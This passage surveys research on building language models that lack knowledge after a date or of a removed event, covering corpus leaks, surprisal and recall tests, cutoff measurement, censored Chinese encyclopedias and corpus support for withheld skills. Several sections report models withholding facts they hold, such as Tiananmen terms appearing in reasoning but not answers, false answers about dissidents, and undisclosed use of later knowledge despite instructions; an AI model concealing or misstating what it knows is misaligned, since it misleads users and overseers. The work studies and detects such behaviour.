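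Liu then had a language model date the books from their titles and opening lines, and deleted paragraphs containing later names or dates. A check using different markers still found problems in the new corpus of 12,262 books, including at least four books that appear to have been written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to another kind of dating error. Their main source lists books by year of printing, but may list a journal or other series by the year it began. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably reached the model through a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series dating from 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 apparently reached an earlier version through the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

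Wrong dates are only one of several routes:

| Route | Example | Attempted remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date metadata | TypewriterLM's corpus included later volumes of old journals | Date each volume separately |
| Later introductions and footnotes | An editor's notes from 1924 remained in Liu's corpus | Delete paragraphs with later names or dates |
| Library stamps and scanning marks | TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produces "Digitized by Google" | Strip out stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses |
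| Transcription by modern models | The software inserted modern facts when reading scanned pages for talkie | Use older software and correct its errors |
| Modern post-training data | The developer of GPT-1900 used answers written by modern models | Build answers from old books |
| Modern AI judges | An early talkie came out of training answering in listicles | Use a model of the period as the judge |

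The remedies have drawbacks. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on text from older transcription software performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern transcription models make fewer mistakes, but they can insert later facts, which is much worse for this purpose than misspelling a word. Levine and colleagues are developing their own transcription system for historical text.

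Even with a perfect corpus, later information could still reach the model by the last two routes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's answers during post-training, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Each rating carries very little information, but over many rounds, training reinforces whatever the judge rates highly, including modern habits of presentation. The ratings seem more likely to pass on style than facts about particular events. After training, search tools can also return later facts, even with a date limit.

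### What talkie knows about the years after 1930

Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president in 1936 and which important laws he had signed. Talkie named Roosevelt, gave his time in office as 1933 to 1937, and listed laws on industrial recovery, farming and emergency banking. It dated the farming and banking laws to 1935, but both are from 1933, and Roosevelt remained president until 1945. Despite these errors, nobody could have produced this list from text written before 1931.

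It isn't entirely clear which version of talkie gave the answer. The main text attributes knowledge of Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, his economic program, to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, but the caption under the exchange attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter model. Both versions probably had it, because the main text describes the larger model as "additionally aware" of some later events, and Luo and colleagues got that model to give the correct starting year for the New Deal in one of their runs.

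The model's knowledge of later events includes details of the Second World War and its aftermath, such as the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the same model doubts that a second world war will happen. A few stray documents could easily produce such patchy knowledge, because they might teach the model to complete certain sentences about the war without changing how it answers a general question about the future. Someone who asked only the general question would wrongly conclude that the cutoff had worked.

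### Measuring surprise

Researchers therefore test many events at once. One method measures how improbable a model finds a description of each event, which Levine and colleagues call its surprisingness. The calculation starts with the loss in nats, added up over all the tokens of the description. Different models divide text into different tokens, so an average per token would not be comparable between them. Dividing by the length in bytes solves this, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits:

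$$\text{surprisingness} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

For example, a loss of 80 nats on a description of 100 bytes gives 80/(0.693 × 100), or about 1.15 bits per byte. A loss of 111 nats on the same description gives about 1.60 bits per byte.

Levine and colleagues calculated the surprisingness of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day." For Talkie, it rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues used HISTORY-EVENT, their collection of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a short introduction and scored only the description and year that followed.

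On these events, talkie before post-training averaged 1.14 bits per byte up to its cutoff and 1.61 afterward, close to the two values in the example. TypewriterLM went from 1.24 to 1.60. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, had a similar average for events of all periods and a slightly lower one for recent events, which suggests that the increases in the other two models don't come from later events being harder to describe predictably. Llama's average rose only for events after its own cutoff in 2023, and HISTORY-EVENT has just 38 of those.

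The cutoffs clearly had an effect. But a model can assign a low probability to a description of an event even when it has information about that event. Later descriptions contain unfamiliar names and words, and their style may differ from that of the old books the model was trained on.

Liu separated some of these causes by training models on different corpora. Liu tested them on a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that describes events year by year and was not in the training data. Liu measured how surprising the text was to each model and divided the result by that of a modern model on the same passages. For a small model with the 1840 cutoff, this ratio was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Adding later court records and books, equal to only 2.7% of the corpus, reduced the figure to 1.16. The results with and without these additions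 began to differ for events of the 1820s, where the added records begin.

This is good evidence that the measure responds to what is in the corpus, and it shows why the curve does not give an exact cutoff date. The original corpus had few court records after 1820, because officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856, so the model's surprise began to rise about 20 years before the nominal cutoff. Familiarity with style also affected surprise. Surprise at events after 1840 was 17% higher for a model trained on text from before 1644 than for the model with the 1840 cutoff, though neither model's training data was meant to cover those years.

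None of Liu's tests would have detected the later text left in the cleaned corpus. Even with the first corpus, which mentioned later emperors thousands of times, only one test revealed the problem. When Liu listed the Qing emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model's top prediction was the start of the next name. A small amount of later text can teach a model a particular fact but barely changes an average over thousands of passages.

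### Recall of events after the cutoff

Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they knew about each event and when it took place. They removed events whose descriptions gave a year, and those that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could not date and explain, which left 1,744 events. Gemini then judged the answers using two tests. The strict test required the correct year and some correct information beyond the description in the question. The relaxed test required only the additional information.

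| Model after post-training | Cutoff | Before cutoff: strict | Before cutoff: relaxed | After cutoff: strict | After cutoff: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, 13 billion parameters | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger question set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller question set | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900, 3.29 billion parameters | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
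| TimeCapsuleLLM, 1.2 billion parameters | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Talkie passed the relaxed test on about nine of 1,025 later events. The first TypewriterLM in the table passed the strict test on about one of 1,168.

The models recalled few events from after their cutoffs, but their results on earlier events matter just as much. On the larger question set, TypewriterLM passed the strict test for only 6.2% of the events its corpus could have covered, so its failure on a later event is weak evidence that the corpus contains no text about that event. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no events from after its cutoff, mainly because it can hardly answer any questions. Talkie's result is much more convincing because it recalled a third of earlier events under the strict test.

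Even so, talkie scored zero on the strict test for events after its cutoff, although HISTORY-EVENT includes the New Deal and talkie had given the right year for it in an earlier run. A model can therefore score zero and still have some leaked knowledge that appears only in some runs.

### Why chance is the wrong baseline

A model would seldom guess the details required by the recall test. Guesses are right much more often on yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and researchers often take any score above chance as a sign of memory. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models only a date and asking whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2% a year, for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

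They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC). If $s_+$ is the model's score for a randomly chosen quarter of strong growth and $s_-$ its score for a randomly chosen quarter of weak growth, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

An AUC of 1 means that the model always ranks the strong quarter higher. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

A ChronoGPT model with a cutoff at the end of 2011 scored 0.64. Its training text could have included some of the earlier outcomes, but it still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which came after the cutoff. Other models without access to the outcomes scored lower, one of them 0.48, so the bias does not always help.

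Strong quarters tend to cluster in certain years. A model's scores may also drift with the date, perhaps because it associates some years or words with growth. If the scores happen to be higher in the strong years, the AUC rises even if the model has not memorized any outcomes. The 52 quarters after 2011 cover only 13 years, so a chance match can have a large effect on the AUC.

Interest rates were an even more extreme case. Arunkumar and colleagues asked DatedGPT models whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered its rate on a given date, using only models with cutoffs before the year in question. The models reached an AUC of 0.79 on 31 changes, while predicting that each change would go the same way as the last one before that year gave only 0.54. The researchers do not know what clue the models were using.

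Liu found a similar problem with the courtesy names that educated Chinese people used alongside their given names. A model trained on text from before 1644 chose the right courtesy name from four options 33% of the time for people born after 1840. Chance is 25%, but a person's given and courtesy names often have related meanings, so a model can do better than chance without having heard of the person.

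The better baseline is a model trained only on text from before the answers existed, tested on the same questions. Six of seven modern models did significantly better on the growth question than ChronoGPT models with cutoffs before each outcome. This is decent evidence that the modern models had memorized something about growth, though apparently not the results of individual quarters. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared quarters within the same year, the modern models scored only 0.53 to 0.62, and there were too few data to distinguish these scores from chance.

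The relaxed scores on HISTORY-EVENT have no such baseline. A model that elaborates on a one-line description will occasionally add a correct detail by luck, so some of talkie's nine apparent leaks may be guesses.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers of ordinary models usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date when the training text is supposed to end. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues showed in *Dated Data* (2024) that this date can be a poor guide to a model's knowledge. They measured how well models predicted successive monthly versions of Wikipedia articles and took the best-predicted month as the effective cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeats the measurement for five more models.

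A model's effective cutoff can be much earlier than its stated one. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which uses questions about dated events, finds that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ends in September 2023, though the paper lists OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024. The model's own answer is September 2021, so asking a model for its cutoff is not much help.

Researchers can check the text of an open corpus directly. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's corpus for passages from the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes. The latest they found was from November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. A model's cutoff can thus differ by subject.

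In the more recent *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat, falls at a constant rate, then stays flat at a lower level. The measured boundary is the first month at the lower level. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamplings of the questions to estimate how uncertain that month is.

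| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

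These boundaries agree with the stated dates better than the older measurements did. The biggest difference is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to give some correct facts from several months after its stated cutoff. But the resampled results go back as far as March, which would fit the stated date, so this is not strong evidence that the model was trained on later text.

The decline can also take many months. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 5.5 started to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. The model was evidently trained on five more months of text without learning enough to answer these questions reliably. One would expect this if models need repetition to learn facts, since people write about an event for years and the corpus contains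 only the first few months of that writing.

It is therefore risky to assume that a model has learned nothing about an event shortly after its stated cutoff, or that it has learned about an event shortly before it.

### Telling a model to ignore later events

Training a new model for each date is expensive, so researchers have tried telling an ordinary model to use only what people knew at the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before all the models' cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 became known after all of them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

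They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

The later questions were barely harder. Human forecasters, judged by their predictions in the first two weeks, scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training did not, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have learned in training.

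The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered outcomes are harder to suppress, which would make the method less effective for questions about elections or wars.

Reading the models' reasoning does not reliably reveal leaks. Some are obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave a probability of 100% that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications from after the date it had been told to respect. But an automated check found no explicit reference to later facts in about 98% of the written reasoning. Models built for extended reasoning made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score.

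The wording and position of the instruction also matter. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009," and that the instruction worked better before the question than after it. A model that separated its knowledge by date should be less sensitive to these differences.

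Newer models did not solve the problem. Averaged over cutoffs of 1, 14 and 30 days before an event, GPT-5.4 gave the correct outcome for 22% of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 for 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 42%. Ding and colleagues count any correct outcome as a leak, but a well-informed person can often predict the next day's news, so the one-day figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 gave the correct outcome 50% of the time with a one-day cutoff but only 7% with a 30-day cutoff. The 30-day figures are better evidence of leakage, and Gemini's was still 41%.

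Ding and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained two Qwen2.5 models to examine proposed answers, identify facts from after a stated cutoff and explain the violation. On questions about single events, leakage in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 77% to under 1%. In longer, encyclopedia-style answers, the share of claims that used later information fell only from 22% to 14%. The training taught the model to check whether facts came from after the cutoff but did not remove later facts from its weights, so a different prompt or a little more training might lead the model to use them again.

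## Removing one event while keeping the text around it

A date cutoff removes an event along with everything that happened afterward. Removing one event from a modern corpus is harder, because people keep writing about its causes, its effects, the people involved and its anniversaries. A filter could find most articles about the 1936 election campaign and its result, but the corpus would still contain accounts of Roosevelt's second inauguration in January 1937, his attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court a few weeks later, and the dispute in 1940 over whether a president should seek a third term. Obituaries of Alf Landon, the Republican candidate, mention his defeat in passing. Statistics textbooks mention it too, because a famous magazine poll predicted that he would win.

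A token filter like Rathi and Radford's could in principle remove passing mentions of the 1936 election and leave the rest of each document. But an article about the dispute of 1940 may never mention that election and still make little sense unless Roosevelt won it. A developer who deleted all such text would lose much of American history after 1936 and end up with something close to a date cutoff. The model's knowledge of the election therefore depends on how many explicit mentions survive and how much it can infer from the remaining text.

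### Censored encyclopedias

Governments have long tried to remove events from the written record, and language models are now trained on what is left. China is the best-studied case. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared two sources of Chinese training text: Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015, and Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia where the Chinese company Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it. Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries, so developers had good reason to train on it. But it had no page on the "June 4th Incident," a common Chinese name for the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, or on the well-known activist Wu'erkaixi. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page for Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

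Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, an older and simpler technique than today's language models. An algorithm reads a corpus and gives each word a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Yang and Roberts took embeddings with 300 numbers per word, which the same algorithm had produced from Baidu Baike and from Wikipedia, and measured whether the words for a subject were closer to positive words, such as synonyms of "stability," or to negative ones, such as synonyms of "chaos." In the Baidu Baike embeddings, words about democracy were half a standard deviation closer to the negative words than in the Wikipedia embeddings, and words about the Communist Party were one standard deviation closer to the positive words.

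The results for dissidents were inconsistent. Their names were much closer to the negative words on one list, but on a second, more general list the difference went the other way. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for the algorithm to form clear associations. Of 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Of the study's results, this one looks most like a knowledge gap, and it appears as inconsistent associations instead of consistently negative ones. The method also understates such gaps because it can only compare words that occur in both sets of embeddings, so any name that censors had removed completely would have dropped out of the comparison.

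The slant carried over into classifiers built on the embeddings. Yang and Roberts trained classifiers on identical labeled headlines and changed only the embeddings. A classifier using Baidu Baike embeddings rated a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative, while one using Wikipedia embeddings rated it as positive. But the two encyclopedias also differ in other ways, including who writes for them, and Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. Embeddings also don't produce statements, so the study doesn't show whether a language model trained on Baidu Baike could accurately describe what happened in 1989.

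### What fills the space

The Chinese state also supplies text of its own. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

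Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material. The same is presumably true of any event that people quote and repost.

To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers to Chinese questions about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model's answer was that China is an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is not an autocracy but a democratic country.

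The experiment measured favorability, not knowledge of particular events, but it suggests that a model trained on a censored corpus might not seem ignorant. If official accounts have replaced the missing text, the model can answer fluently from those accounts, and a test that only counts "I don't know" responses would miss the gap.

The effect was also strongest when the question was in Chinese, and weaker in languages that share few tokens with Chinese. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and about half the time on questions about other subjects. Waight and colleagues could not compare any commercial model with a version trained without state media,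 so the evidence that state media caused this difference is indirect. Still, anyone testing a model for a censored event should ask in more than one language.

### Missing or withheld

Chinese models often fail to describe events such as the Tiananmen killings. This could be because their training data lacked these events or because post-training taught the models not to discuss them. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from Chinese developers refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models.

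Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left certain events, especially protests, largely absent from Chinese online text. If this were the main cause of the refusals, the Chinese models would probably do about as well as the others when asked in English. They did refuse somewhat less often in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be odd if the Chinese models were just worse at politics. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

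Refusing only certain subjects is a sign of knowledge, because something has to recognize those subjects. A separate filter on the developer's website could do this, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found the pattern in Chinese models that outsiders can download. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, they gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the country. Chinese models refused much more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. The study cannot establish which stage of development produced this difference. Because it tested requests for help, it shows that the models recognize sensitive subjects, but not that they can recount what happened.

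False answers are harder to interpret. In Pan and Xu's tests, an answer from one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Post-training might have produced this answer, but a model that had never learned who Liu was could easily have generated a similar one.

Elicitation tests are meant to settle such cases by changing the circumstances of a question, or sometimes the model itself, to find facts that the ordinary answer left out. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models sometimes gave correct answers on subjects they usually lied about. The models could also judge whether their own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model could, so the facts on those subjects were clearly in the weights. But the researchers chose their 90 test questions from a much larger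 set and preferred those that sometimes drew a truthful answer. This makes sense for studying concealment, but it tends to leave out facts the models lack.

DeepSeek offers more direct evidence because it writes out its reasoning before answering. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of 646 politically sensitive topics, of which only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. In other cases, sensitive terms appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, an omission that a gap in the training data can't explain.

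In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) developed a way to find hidden behaviors in a model without knowing in advance what they are, and tested it on political censorship, among other behaviors. They fine-tuned a reference model to reproduce another model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. When they compared Qwen2.5 before and after post-training, the method picked out prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects far more often than chance. This is consistent with the view that post-training added the sensitivity, though Haselhorst and colleagues do not call it deliberate.

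Withholding text from training may not explain every gap. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model with 8 billion parameters gives to true and false statements. The model gave a clearly higher probability to the true statement that the Chinese government sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989 than to three false ones. But it gave the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre a lower probability than a false alternative. The model might have learned about the massacre but not about its later censorship, which censored text would hardly discuss. Alternatively, post-training could have lowered the probability of the second statement. One example of each kind isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

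Most of the evidence suggests that models know about Tiananmen but withhold what they know. This is unsurprising, since a corpus with a reasonable amount of text from outside China would contain far more mentions of the event than the hundreds or thousands that Kandpal and colleagues found useful for recall. Chinese censorship has removed many explicit accounts from only one country's text, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer removed them from the whole corpus. Dissidents who are less famous abroad would make a better test.

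### Working out what the corpus leaves out

*Position* (2026), a paper warning that governments could use AI safety methods for censorship, treats pretraining filters as especially powerful. It argues that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless post-training or the prompt supplies it. This claim is too strong if the model can infer the information from other documents. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning when the relevant facts are scattered across the training data and absent from the prompt.

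The classic demonstration is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which invented code names for five places, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of each place's distance and direction from known cities. One statement put City 50337 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized figures. Paris can be identified only by combining several statements.

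The model was fine-tuned on 5,045 statements about each place. When asked which city a code name stood for, with no statements in the prompt and no written reasoning, it gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. It could also combine its conclusion with knowledge from before fine-tuning, for example to pick out a food typical of the country.

This ability had limits on other tasks. GPT-3.5 learned simple arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs and could then write their definitions, but it struggled with more complicated functions. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, the model identified them more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. In 2024, the researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could make the much more complex inferences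 that would matter for safety. Both models are now long out of date, so these failures are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

The city experiment was also easier than inferring a missing event would usually be. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. It also trained on thousands of statements in a similar form, whereas the hints in a real corpus are scattered among unrelated documents. But the researchers suggest that the variety of a real corpus might help.

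The label comparison fits the 1936 election fairly well, because a model would know about Roosevelt and Landon and would only have to work out which one won. But the corpus may contain nothing that corresponds to an unexpected disaster or massacre, so the model would have to reconstruct the event from its consequences. That seems much harder, and the experiment doesn't test it.

Later results were mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which always answered in German. They put examples of a chatbot's behavior in the prompt and asked the model to name the chatbot. GPT-4o could identify the German-speaking chatbot but mostly failed on the other two. After reading replies full of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely to name the chatbot that spoke that way. It was better at describing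 the behavior, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the name from the behavior.

### How much data each step takes

An inference can also take several steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the resources needed grow with the number of steps when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about invented people, such as who taught whom. A two-step question might ask for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The training data included every individual fact and some of the possible questions, and the researchers tested the models on the rest.

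With 500 people and 20 kinds of relation, about 20,000 two-step training questions were enough for almost perfect accuracy, but the same number of three-step questions gave only 2.5%. The models needed ten times as many questions to learn three steps and 100 times as many to learn four. On a smaller set of people and relations, they needed five and 20 times as many, respectively.

The main cause was the number of combinations. Twenty relations make 400 possible two-step chains but 160,000 four-step ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the models learned four-step questions from the original amount of data. Teaching shorter chains first also considerably reduced the data needed, though the amount still grew with each step.

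These figures come from tiny models learning to combine facts for the first time, so they don't predict how many documents a large model would need. But they suggest that when the text never states an event, its distant consequences are much less useful for inferring it than its immediate ones. Roosevelt's second inauguration is one step from the election result, while a law later upheld by a judge he appointed is several steps away.

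Written reasoning largely avoids this problem, because the model can work through one step at a time. Suppose a model was trained on no text about the 1936 election. It could still recall that Roosevelt took the oath again in January 1937 and that presidents do so after winning an election, then conclude that he won. Neither a search of the corpus nor a test that demands an immediate answer would reveal that the model could infer this. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered at most 20% of facts that models had not encoded. But those were ordinary facts from Wikipedia, and the figure would probably be higher for an event with many well-documented consequences.

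### Chess without checks

The evidence so far concerns isolated inferences. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much the rest of a corpus teaches about something a developer has withheld. Much of their work uses chess, where software can determine exactly what counts as an example. They trained small language models on records of online games, with each move as one token. A king under attack is in check, and the player's next move must end the attack. Only some otherwise legal moves do this.

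Marosi and Antal removed every chess game that contained a check. About 94% of games contain one, so they had to replace most of the data with other games that had none. They then gave the models the opening moves of new games, up to the first check, and looked at how the models ranked the legal replies. Models trained without checks gave the top rank to the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models.

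This result is striking, but it covers only part of the skill. The comparison leaves out illegal replies, so it measures only how good the models' legal moves were. The models could have learned much of that from positions without checks, where moves are often good for the same reasons.

A harder test used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swapped legality. A model passed a pair if it preferred the legal move in both positions, so a model that ignored the board would score zero. Models trained without checks passed 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million, while fully trained models passed 93–97%. The models trained without checks had therefore learned something about escaping check, and the larger one had learned more.

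Another experiment, much like the loss masking described earlier, kept all the games but did not train the model to predict replies to check. A model with 64 million parameters then put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. The first model had learned a great deal about chess from the rest of the corpus, but not that a player must respond to check.

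### Corpus support

Marosi and Antal use a single number, the corpus support, to measure how much a model learns from the rest of the corpus, in units of what it would have learned from the withheld examples. They compare models with the same background loss (prediction error on everything outside the withheld examples), so differences in general progress don't affect the comparison.

Let *f* be the share of examples that the developer keeps. Marosi and Antal assume that the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), change in a straight line between a model that trained on none of the examples and one that trained on all of them:

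$$\text{odds}(f) = f\,\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(0)$$

They define the corpus support *t* by setting odds(0)/odds(1) equal to *t*/(1 + *t*). One can think of the full model as having 1 unit of support from the examples and *t* units from everything else. Dividing the equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{log odds shift} = \ln\frac{f+t}{1+t}$$

Suppose a fully trained model gives the right answer with probability 0.9, which is odds of 9. If the developer keeps no examples and *t* is 0.15, the odds fall to 9 × 0.15/1.15, or about 1.17, and the probability to 0.54. If *t* is 0.015, the odds fall to about 0.13 and the probability to 0.12. The same calculation for other shares gives:

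| Share of examples kept | Probability if *t* = 0.15 | Probability if *t* = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A perfect filter works well when corpus support is low, but still leaves the model with a better than even chance when support is high. Examples that the filter misses matter more when support is low. Missing a tenth of them raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.50 when *t* is 0.015, but only from 0.54 to 0.66 when *t* is 0.15.

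The two values of *t* roughly match the start and end of the range that Marosi and Antal measured in chess. Corpus support fell from about 0.15 to 0.015 as the models improved, and model size made no clear difference. A model trained without the examples still improves, but more slowly than the fully trained one, as in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. The example keeps the full model's probability at 0.9 to show the effect of *t* alone. In a real training run, that probability would rise too.

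The formula also applies to one question or position at a time. When Marosi and Antal pooled many chess positions, the overall shift was 55–67% as large, because some positions were easier than others. A developer should therefore not apply the formula directly to an average test score.

### Where the formula worked

The formula needs no fitted constants if researchers have trained both a full model and one with none of the examples. They can read *t* from the second model and predict what happens at shares in between. Marosi and Antal did this for chess and for country capitals. For capitals, they used models with 7 billion parameters trained on web text, and did not train them to predict the capital when it appeared shortly after the country's name. They also tried the formula on six other skills:

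| Withheld skill | Typical error without fitting | Typical error after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: escaping check, 9.7 million parameters | 0.04 | not needed |
| Chess: escaping check, 64 million parameters | 0.09 | not needed |
| Country capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.14 | not needed |
| English: "is" or "are" and similar choices | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Othello (a board game): only one legal move | 0.32 | 0.19 |
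| Chemical notation: closing a branch | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Othello: no legal move, so the player must pass | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Chemical notation: closing a ring | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Nested brackets: closing the right one | 1.71 | 0.39 |

The errors are in log odds. If the true probability is 0.5, an error of 0.14 could give a prediction of 0.53, an error of 0.80 a prediction of 0.69, and an error of 1.71 a prediction of 0.85. Marosi and Antal's prediction was therefore precise for chess, decent for capitals and poor for several other skills. The fitted versions were better, but fitting them requires results from models trained on some of the examples, so they are less useful for predicting those results.

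The capitals test is the closest to ordinary factual knowledge, but it covered only one share, 30%, with two random seeds. The formula's error of 0.14 is small compared with the 0.31 difference between the two seeds' measured shifts and the 0.61 error from assuming no corpus support. But in one seed, late in training, the measured shifts were close to what the formula predicts with no corpus support. By then, the rest of the corpus may have been contributing very little to the model's knowledge of capitals compared with the examples.

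### From rules and capitals to a single event

The formula cannot predict what a model will know about an event after a developer removes every mention. At *f* = 0 it is true by definition, because Marosi and Antal obtain *t* from a model trained with no examples. Someone would have to train such a model for that event. Using a small model might require less compute. In web text, the effects of withholding some examples from models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted the effects for 7-billion-parameter models quite well. But small models remember few rare facts, so they might know too little about the event for its removal to have a measurable effect.

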